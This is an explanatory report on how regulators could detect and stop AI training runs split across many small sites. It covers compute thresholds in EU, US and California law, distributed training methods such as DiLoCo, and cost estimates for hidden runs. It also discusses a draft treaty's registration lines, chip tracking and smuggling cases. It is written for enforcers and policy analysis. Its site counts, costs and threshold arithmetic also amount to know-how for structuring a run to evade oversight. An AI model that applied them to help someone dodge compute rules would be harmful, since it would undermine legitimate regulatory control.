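# Detecting and stopping AI training runs spread across many sites

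## Compute thresholds and training across many sites

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and computing power, or "compute", that developers use to build and run it. Its main instrument is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Regulators measure this compute as the total FLOP in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Some rules apply to hardware instead and set a registration line, the size above which the owner of a cluster of chips must declare it to the authorities.

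Both kinds of threshold are easiest to enforce when a large training run takes place in one large building. A developer trying to avoid them could divide the run among many small sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. The authority would then have to find the chips, establish that they are training a model, work out which sites are part of the same run, and stop it.

### Why regulators count compute

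Governments worry about what a model can do, but compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as the European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission uses compute anyway because it combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, even before the model exists.

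Compute is also physical, unlike data and algorithms. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that the most advanced models have come from hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. This leaves a large footprint of buildings, power and deliveries, and most organisations capable of it are big enough to have compliance departments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) starts from the same picture of huge single clusters. When presenting the paper, Kryś and colleagues summed up the appeal of such clusters in four words from earlier work by Sastry and others: detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. An inspector can see a large cluster and count its chips, a government can deny chips to a particular buyer, and only a few firms own chips in great numbers.

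The method has limits that more inspection would not remove. A building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the model inside is for medical research or for crime. Small models can also do harm, but Shavit's scheme does not cover them, because policing them would mean watching what people do on their own computers. Once a forbidden run has finished, anyone holding the resulting model can copy it without trace. An enforcer who relies on monitoring compute therefore has to act during training or deter the run beforehand.

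### The thresholds in law

The United States set the first national threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about the run, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

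The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips before a large run begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its hardware. These rules apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which the Commission interprets to include some internal uses. They probably wouldn't cover a model that its developer trained in secret and never used in Europe.

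These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Refusing to answer a request for information is a separate offence, which may help an investigator who has suspicions but little evidence.

Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold is in dispute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and member governments. The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. A low threshold makes more work for an enforcer because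 more lawful runs cross it, and because a run that barely crosses it needs fewer chips and is easier to hide.

California's SB 53 returned to the American figure of 10^26. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, must publish a transparency report when deploying it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The statute provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting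 by January 2027, which must consider, among other criteria, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

These rules require developers to report, test and publish, but none of them forbids a training run, whatever its size. A company that hid a run today would therefore be avoiding scrutiny and some expense, which is a weaker motive than avoiding a ban. Shavit's monitoring scheme is also meant to support stricter rules, which could require approval for runs or ban them outright, including rules agreed between rival countries.

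Splitting a training run across sites can change how much of its compute an authority can see, but it does not reduce the amount that counts toward legal thresholds. The European Commission counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This explicitly includes the compute behind every version when a developer merges or averages separately trained versions of a model. California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to that of the original run. If ten sites each contribute 2 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, and the developer must give the same notice as if all the chips had been at one site.

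### Measuring the size of a run

For most large language models a short formula gives the compute to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips perform about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change in response to the error. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

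One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The European threshold is about 130 times larger than that, and the Californian one about 1,300 times.

A developer can calculate a training run's compute from N and D, but an enforcer looking for a hidden run doesn't know those values and has to estimate the compute from the hardware. The estimate is the product of the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The Commission accepts either method from developers, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

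The hardware method usually takes the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, as its unit. Analysts express the computing capacity of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The Commission's worked figures put the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves half of that. One chip then contributes about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would need a little over three weeks for that run, and nearly eight months for one of 10^26 FLOP. Until recently, ten sites with a thousand chips each would have taken much longer than one site with ten thousand, because of the way the parts of a training run depend on each other. The calculation above ignores this dependence and gives the same time for both.

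### How copies of a model train together

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and receives its own share of the training data. Training then goes round in a loop:

1. Each copy processes a small batch of its data, compares its predictions with the real text, and computes a correction for every one of its parameters.
2. The groups send each other their corrections and average them.
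3. Every copy applies the same averaged correction, which makes all the copies identical again, and the next batch begins.

The exchange in the middle is synchronisation. Without it, each group would train a different model on a fraction of the data.

Synchronisation moves a lot of data because every parameter has a correction. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the standard method has to send roughly that much data after each batch, every few seconds, for months. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds and synchronisation inside a data centre takes 1 second, so the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. If the copies were in different cities, connected only by the public internet, and synchronisation took 60 seconds, the chips would work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time, and a three-week run would take most of a year. This is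 why large-scale training used to need the very fast cabling of a data centre, and why regulators could assume that a large run would take place in a large building.

Synchronising less often is the obvious remedy, and in its crude form it works badly. The copies drift apart, and averaging models that have gone in different directions gives a poor model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found a way around this with two levels of learning. All sites begin a round with the same shared model. Each then trains its own copy alone for hundreds of steps, with no contact at all. When the round ends, each site reports only how far its copy has moved from the starting point. If θ is the shared model at the start, θᵢ is the copy at site i at the end, and there are k sites, the average movement is

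Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

A second learning procedure applies Δ to the shared model as one large correction. It also uses the direction of corrections from earlier rounds, which steadies the process. The sites receive the new shared model and start again.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and communicated 500 times less than the standard method requires. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same data, compute and time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. In the internet example of Kryś and colleagues, synchronising 500 times less often raises the share of time that the chips spend working from 6.25% to over 97%.

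Other results in the same paper are less favourable to someone with many small sites. A single worker that used the same total compute as eight DiLoCo workers, by taking eight times as many ordinary steps over a longer period, reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than their 15.02. Increasing the number of DiLoCo workers from eight to 64, with eight times the compute, improved perplexity only to 14.96. The models had at most 400 million parameters, and results at that size prove little about a run near a legal threshold. Kryś and colleagues cite later work by Charles and others in which the method did better as models grew, and several groups have since tried it in real runs between distant sites.

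With DiLoCo, each site still has to hold and train a full copy of the model, with its chips close together and well connected. For a large model, this sets a minimum site size, and inspectors may be able to find sites that big. Researchers have also looked for ways to spread a single copy over several sites, but in 2025 Kryś and colleagues still considered it an open question whether this could achieve comparable reductions in communication.

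### Distributed and decentralised training

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably for this kind of training. Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing them because the two kinds of training raise different problems for a regulator. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips to a run that nobody is in charge of.

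AI companies already commonly train models across multiple sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, probably because of the electricity required. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in any one place. Neither company has published the distances between its sites, but Kryś and colleagues point to a Google region in Iowa and Nebraska with data centres roughly 100 kilometres apart. These are large, well-known and legitimate facilities with excellent private connections. An enforcer who finds two data centres exchanging model updates therefore needs to check whether anyone declared the run, since the exchange is not suspicious in itself.

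Decentralised training began instead in open-source and blockchain communities that want an alternative to the big companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The goal is a network in which participants join without anyone's permission, check each other's work cryptographically, and carry on when some drop out. No project had fully achieved this when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and most still had an organisation that assigned the work. If one did succeed, a regulator would have no company to fine and no operator it could order to stop.

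A developer who splits a run to avoid a threshold is doing distributed training, even if it uses software from the decentralised projects. One party is behind the run, with one purpose and usually one budget, which gives an investigator something to look for.

### Who might split a run

Much depends on who that party is. A cloud customer rents chips from companies that own data centres and never handles the hardware itself. Each provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. But if the customer rents from several providers, this evidence is split among competitors who do not normally share it.

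When a private owner buys chips and runs them on its own premises, there is no provider to question, so the authority must first find out that the chips are there. When Shavit described his monitoring scheme in 2023, hundreds of thousands of specialised chips were already in circulation. Many lacked the security features that the scheme relies on, and some were in places that governments might never be able to identify.

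The hardest case is a state that trains models itself or protects a company that does. A regulator can demand records and bring charges at home, but it can hold another government only to what that government has agreed to, and must otherwise rely on what its own country's intelligence services can discover. Such agreements exist in other fields. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors make random visits to its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Shavit models the violator as a "covert adversary", which breaks a rule only when it can still appear to comply. That seems to describe a company with customers and money to lose, but it fits a state less well because a government may decide to accept being caught.

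For companies, the nearest precedent comes from banking. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and some customers avoid this by depositing $9,000 at a time. This is called structuring, and it is an offence even if the money was earned legally. In compute structuring, a developer similarly splits or alters computing jobs so that each stays below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe a customer who divides one training run between different cloud providers and runs the parts in parallel. They think methods like DiLoCo have made this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

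Splitting a training run differs from splitting a bank deposit in one way that helps the enforcer. Someone who divides $90,000 into ten deposits of $9,000 still has the full $90,000, and the deposits don't depend on one another. The parts of a training run have to stay in contact until the model is finished, and they may well produce a worse model than the same chips would have produced in one place.

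## Estimating the cost of a hidden run and setting the registration line

Before an authority can set a registration line, it needs to estimate what a hidden run would cost and how many sites it would take. It can use the cost to judge which developers could attempt one, and the number of sites to judge how many chances inspectors would have to find it. The best evidence comes from groups that openly train models over the internet.

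### Internet-based runs so far

INTELLECT-1, by the start-up Prime Intellect, was one of the first sizeable models trained across many sites. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used up to 14 sites with 112 H100s between them, and Prime Intellect chose who could take part.

In March, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest distributed run to date, which trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1 and roughly a twentieth of the European threshold. About 20 participants contributed at any one time, each with a server of eight chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and software running on a blockchain scored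 each contribution before adding it to the model.

The 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 scored higher on several tests of common sense, and Lidin and colleagues warn that the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in where they were trained. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so better data probably accounts for some of the result. Splitting the work may have made the model worse, but it still reached respectable quality.

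Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), published a few months before Covenant-72B, found that the compute in internet-based runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year. The largest conventional runs were growing fivefold a year. Internet-based runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier as Epoch then estimated it, but if both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

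Epoch AI doubted that decentralized training networks would keep growing at their recent pace, because volunteer projects would run short of chips. The largest volunteer computing project in history, the protein simulator folding@home, would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. A network with about $30 billion in equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27. These comparisons suggested that networks had room to grow between 30 and 3,000 times, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that they would catch up with the frontier this decade. This is only mildly reassuring for an enforcer, because a developer hiding a run doesn't need volunteers and can buy or rent as many chips as its budget and suppliers allow.

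No published internet-based run since March has used more compute than Covenant-72B. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, so the trend seems to have slowed, unless a larger, unannounced run is under way. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a later model with 100 billion parameters, but the company stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or less than 10^21 FLOP. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that the Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days and used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP from 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer chips. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came out of a contest in which participants kept trying to improve on the best version so far, rather than a single synchronised run.

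Kryś and colleagues left open in 2025 whether a single copy of a model could be spread over several sites. Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B are small, but they were both trained this way over the internet. Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place, and Pluralis-8B reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional run. If these methods work for larger models, a site will no longer need room for a complete copy, and inspectors will not be able to assume that sites have a minimum size.

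### A model of the cost

All of these runs are well below the legal thresholds, so any estimate for a run that crosses one must be extrapolated. The most detailed estimate is in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), by Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper assumes a well-funded developer whose sites each have no more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the lowest registration line anyone has proposed. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband, and the run can last about two years. A simulator then looks for the cheapest arrangement for a run of a given size.

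The calculation starts with raw compute, all the operations that the chips perform for training. Splitting the run wastes some of this, so the simulator multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η (eta), between 0 and 1:

C_local = C_raw × η

The result is the single-site equivalent, the compute that would have achieved the same training in one well-connected cluster. η combines several losses. Drift between copies that synchronise only occasionally reduces it by 2% to 10% in the cases Rahman studied, and compressing the updates to suit a slow connection reduces it by about 1%. By far the largest loss in most cases comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, falling as copies are added and rising as the model grows. When sites share a copy between them, compressing the intermediate results they pass to each other adds a further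 loss.

A second factor, χ (chi), allows for a model of the wrong proportions. For any amount of compute there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data, which researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. A developer with one big cluster can choose that balance. One with many small sites may have no room for a model of the right size, and has to train a smaller one on more data than it can make good use of. Rahman calls this overtraining and multiplies again:

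C_quality = C_local × χ

C_quality is the quality-adjusted compute, the amount that an efficient single-site run would need to produce an equally good model. In the simulator's cheapest arrangement for reaching 10^25 FLOP, for example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives a single-site equivalent of 10^25. Multiplying that by a χ of about 0.63 gives a C_quality of roughly 6.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the operations the developer paid for.

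European rules count the raw figure without discounting it for inefficiency, so this developer would cross the threshold a little over a third of the way through the run.

### The price of each threshold

Rahman gives results for the compute thresholds in current laws and proposals, and for runs the size of some well-known models:

| Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | Sites | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
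|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (size of GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91.3 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (size of Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

This section uses GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 only as measures of size. They came out in 2023 and 2024, and current models are far better than either. Developers have since learned to get more from the same compute, so a hidden run with GPT-4's compute would now produce a much better model than GPT-4.

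The costs cover the chips, servers and networking equipment, all bought at the start. They leave out electricity, premises, staff and the cost of keeping the operation secret. The actual total would be higher, particularly with hundreds of sites to look after.

Going from a 10^25 run to a 10^26 run multiplies the hardware cost by about 124, from $30.7 million to $3.8 billion, and the number of sites by about 138. Quality-adjusted compute rises only by a factor of about 3.3, from 6.4 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25, so each unit of it costs almost 40 times as much in the larger run. Returns are already poor in much smaller runs, where tripling the number of sites from 34 to 101 triples the cost but adds only about a fifth to the quality-adjusted compute.

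Overtraining explains part of this. The model in the 10^26 run is barely larger than the one in the 10^25 run, so most of the extra compute goes to more data, and the model trains on 51 times the ideal amount for its size. Idle hardware explains the rest. Each site in the 10^26 run contributes only about a fifteenth as much raw compute as a site in the 10^25 run. At this size the simulator has sites share copies of the model, and with ordinary broadband they presumably spend most of their time waiting for one another.

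An honest developer using one large site would face none of these losses, and its hardware cost would rise roughly in line with compute. Compared with that developer's hardware bill, the bill for a hidden run is about a quarter higher at 10^24, about three times as high at 10^25 and more than 30 times as high at 10^26. A small company could afford a hidden run at 10^24, and a well-funded start-up could afford one at 10^25. At 10^26, the hardware would cost billions of dollars, which only a state or one of the richest technology companies could spend on a single run. Such a company would have little reason to, because California's law, which uses the 10^26 threshold, sets penalties of only up to $1 million. An outright ban would give more reason to hide a run, especially to a state.

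### How far to trust the figures

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. The 34-site case is a moderate extrapolation, with about twice as many copies and a model ten times larger. The 10^26 case has more than 2,000 copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, falls between the experiments and these cases in scale and provided a useful check. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, which is consistent with the simulator. Its updates could be compressed much more than Rahman had assumed, and Rahman adjusted the simulator to match. But Covenant-72B had only about 20 participants and a twentieth of the compute of a 10^25 run, so it is not evidence about runs with thousands of sites.

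The treatment of shared copies is especially uncertain. With more cautious assumptions about the harm done by compressing intermediate results, Rahman finds that quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. In the newest experiments, however, Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B shared copies between sites and still ran at more than 60% of normal efficiency, whereas Rahman's sites appear to be idle most of the time. The two projects had somewhat faster connections than Rahman assumes, and both used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Even so, if their methods work for larger runs, $3.8 billion could be a considerable overestimate, so an authority shouldn't treat it as a minimum.

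The simulator also favours the developer by supplying as much fresh training data as a run can use. Rahman acknowledges that the largest cases would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has yet gathered from the open web. But Rahman's figures for model size and compute imply about 28 trillion tokens for the 10^25 run and more than 200 trillion for the 10^26 run, so the shortfall looks worse than Rahman acknowledges. Marin, an open research project, is using 18 trillion tokens for its largest model (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A developer without enough data would have to repeat what it had, and a model learns less from each repetition.

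The penalty for overtraining, by contrast, is probably too harsh in moderate cases. Companies often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to use. A developer planning heavy use of its model might be content with the proportions that small sites impose at 10^25 FLOP. The formula behind the penalty also comes from models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman says it could be wrong in either direction for larger ones.

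Epoch AI separately estimated from published experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduced it by the same factor, 34 copies would waste half the compute and 10,000 would waste five-sixths. Rahman's η of 0.37 for 34 sites implies a larger loss, of nearly two-thirds.

The estimates for 10^24 and 10^25 are probably right to within a factor of two or three, which is enough to show that both thresholds are within reach of a private company. The estimate for 10^26 is much less reliable, because scarce data could make such a run worse than the table indicates, and better ways of sharing a model between sites could make it far cheaper.

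### Matching the registration line to the training limit

These results depend heavily on how large a site can be before its owner has to register it. If c is the raw compute that one site just under the line can perform in the time available, the number of sites for a run with a single-site equivalent of C is about

k = C / (η × c)

as long as the sites are not held up waiting for one another. Rahman's sites each manage about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. For a run of 10^25 with an η of 0.37, the formula gives 34.

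Halving the line halves c and so at least doubles the number of sites. The number will usually more than double, because η falls as copies are added. The total number of chips and the cost of buying them change much less. A lower line therefore does relatively little to make the run unaffordable. Its main effect is to give inspectors more sites to find and force the developer to involve more people.

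If the registration line is too high, a developer can avoid it without splitting a run across sites. President Biden's 2023 order called for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Running at half its peak speed, a cluster just under that line could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The government would have had to rely on the developer to report the run.

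The line of 16 H100-equivalents comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also work at MIRI, which believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They say the political will does not exist yet. The treaty is still the most useful proposal for studying hidden runs because it is the strictest and specifies both a limit on training and a line for hardware.

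The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would have no oversight. For models that already exist, the treaty would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these were free to download, so the coalition could only try to prevent people from substantially improving them, not from using them.

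Scher and colleagues set the ban below the size of the leading models of the time (DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They also wanted a margin for progress in training methods, which by one estimate cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The registration line would have to fall at the same rate, until it covered ordinary home computers. The treaty therefore restricts research into better methods, which is one of its most contentious features.

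The ban would apply to more than the largest companies. Marin, which has ten staff, began training its latest model in August 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the proposed limit.

The treaty sets the registration line in its definition of a "covered chip cluster". The first draft defined this as any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips were in one place, had connections totalling more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or worked together over a network. Governments would have 120 days to place these clusters in declared facilities open to inspection. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep smaller collections without declaring them.

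Scher and colleagues set the registration line at 16 H100s partly because of how long an undeclared cluster would need to break the rules. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24, which they considered "somewhat impractical". The line should also leave ordinary people unaffected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. A lower line would be harder to enforce because clusters become difficult to find below about 100 chips, but they accept that the coalition might have to lower it to eight.

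Rahman's results show how little protection this gives against a second site. If one undeclared cluster can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, two can reach it sooner, for $1.6 million. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level they thought dangerous with 2025 methods, so a violation on that scale would not be alarming in itself. The 34-site case matters more because it exceeds the ban tenfold, with hardware that would cost about as much as an expensive office building.

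### Adding a limit on memory

The original definition covered these networks, because it counted any chips working together on the same job as one cluster, wherever they were. But an inspector who found one site would see a legal number of chips with an ordinary internet connection, and the owner could deny that they worked with chips elsewhere. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". The drafters had set the connection limit at 25 gigabits per second because almost no home has a connection that fast and most developers thought slower ones were useless for training, a view that Covenant-72B disproved.

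The institute responded by amending the definition of a covered cluster. A set of chips now counts if it exceeds the computing capacity of 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is 80 gigabytes for each H100. The memory limit covers the fast memory attached to AI chips, which has to hold the model and its working data during training.

A limit on memory helps because some chips have more memory relative to their speed than others. By Rahman's calculation, a site could stay within the original line and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. It could then hold a larger model, which overtraining and the averaging of many copies would degrade less. The amendment cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer who wants to train a larger model has to spread each copy over several sites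 and accept the communication losses.

Both of MIRI's publications say that a hidden run would need about five times as many sites as before, but they disagree about the cost. MIRI's April post, a summary of research it had yet to publish, said the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's paper, which followed in May, gives an increase of roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. The paper's figure is better to use because it applies to a stated size of run and comes with the model behind it. Cost rises less than the number of sites because the memory limit allows fewer chips at each. For the 34-site run, a fivefold increase in sites and a 50% increase in cost would mean about 170 sites and $46 million.

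The amendment would mainly make a hidden run easier to detect. An extra $15 million is unlikely to deter a developer who was ready to spend $31 million on breaking an international ban, but 136 more sites would need premises, deliveries and maintenance staff. Rahman therefore rates the memory limit as only moderately effective by itself, and recommends it because it gives investigators more to find.

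The amendment also has no effect on some sizes of run. In Rahman's cheapest arrangements for both 10^24 and 10^26, every site already stays within 1,280 gigabytes, so the amendment doesn't raise the cost of the two-site run that crosses the treaty's own limit. It does affect runs in the middle of the range, roughly from the size of DeepSeek-V3 to that of Llama 3.1.

Rahman expects little inconvenience for ordinary users. Research workstations with four to eight chips fall below the 1,280-gigabyte limit, and so does a standard eight-chip H100 server, which has 640 gigabytes. Computer-graphics firms mostly use chips with a different type of memory. Rahman also says that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, but this understates the burden, because the limit would also cover clusters between 1,280 and 4,000 gigabytes.

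Newer hardware adds to this burden. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, like those each Covenant-72B participant ran, has the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, which exceeds even the original line of 16. Registering it might not be enough, since Scher and colleagues expect that some small clusters would have to move into large monitored data centres, where their owners could still use them remotely. They don't consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way, but a university department would no longer be able to keep such a server in its own building. As chips improve, more of these machines will cross a line fixed at 16 H100s. The coalition could raise the line to spare them, but a hidden run would then need fewer sites.

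## Finding unregistered chips and sites

Owners of clusters above the registration threshold must register them, but the authority still has to look for owners who don't. It can trace chips from the factory to their current holders, or look for buildings with the electricity use and waste heat of a data centre. If neither works, it has to rely on people who know about a site and on the records of whoever paid for it.

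### Accounting for the chips

So few companies make advanced chips that governments could realistically count the new ones. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make the memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this concentration would let governments follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to the building where its owner installs it. A registry would record each step, and an authority would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that for the next few years nobody could build a secret factory that could make such chips.

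The chips already in use are a harder problem because there are now about 20.2 million of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owns them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding, but the figure is a guess about how many chips investigators could trace.

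The units are also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents but give these totals in "chips". Newer chips such as the B200 are faster than the H100, so a million physical chips could equal considerably more than a million H100-equivalents. The comparison below counts each chip as one H100.

The 34-site run at 10^25 FLOP would need at most 34 × 16 = 544 chips, about 0.05% of a million-chip gap. To detect them by subtraction, an authority would have to count the world's chips to within about 0.003%. The run at 10^26 FLOP, with 4,706 sites, would need about 75,000 chips, or 7.5% of the gap. Investigators might notice that many missing, but only after they had explained nine-tenths of the gap.

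A hidden run could use chips whose owners are known. Epoch AI knows who owns most chips, but it has identified the buildings that house them for only about 15%, partly because it looked only for large facilities. A company with 10,000 chips on its books could keep 544 of them at an unexpected site without changing the ownership figures. A useful registry therefore needs an address for every chip and a way to check it.

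The registry would also need to include small owners. Under the draft treaty, a site with 16 H100s would not appear in it. If the registry recorded every sale, an official could see that one buyer had ordered equipment for 34 addresses. This would work only if buyers gave their real names and the chips stayed where the seller sent them.

### Chips that disappear after a sale

Recent smuggling cases show how often those two conditions fail. American export rules prohibit selling Nvidia's best chips to China without a licence, which gives sellers and officials a reason to keep track of them. Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had followed the law.

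The largest of these cases concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology. An updated indictment on 8 December added a Chinese electronics executive. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to smuggling. One defendant, a broker, has pleaded guilty. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, two other defendants are beyond the reach of American authorities, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

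Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) describes an allegation that the defendants set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect after the real ones had gone to China. They also allegedly used an intermediary company to hide who the customers were. Some of Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and prosecutors say the co-founder pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". If the allegations are true, the paperwork was in order and the number of boxes was right, but neither was evidence of where the chips were.

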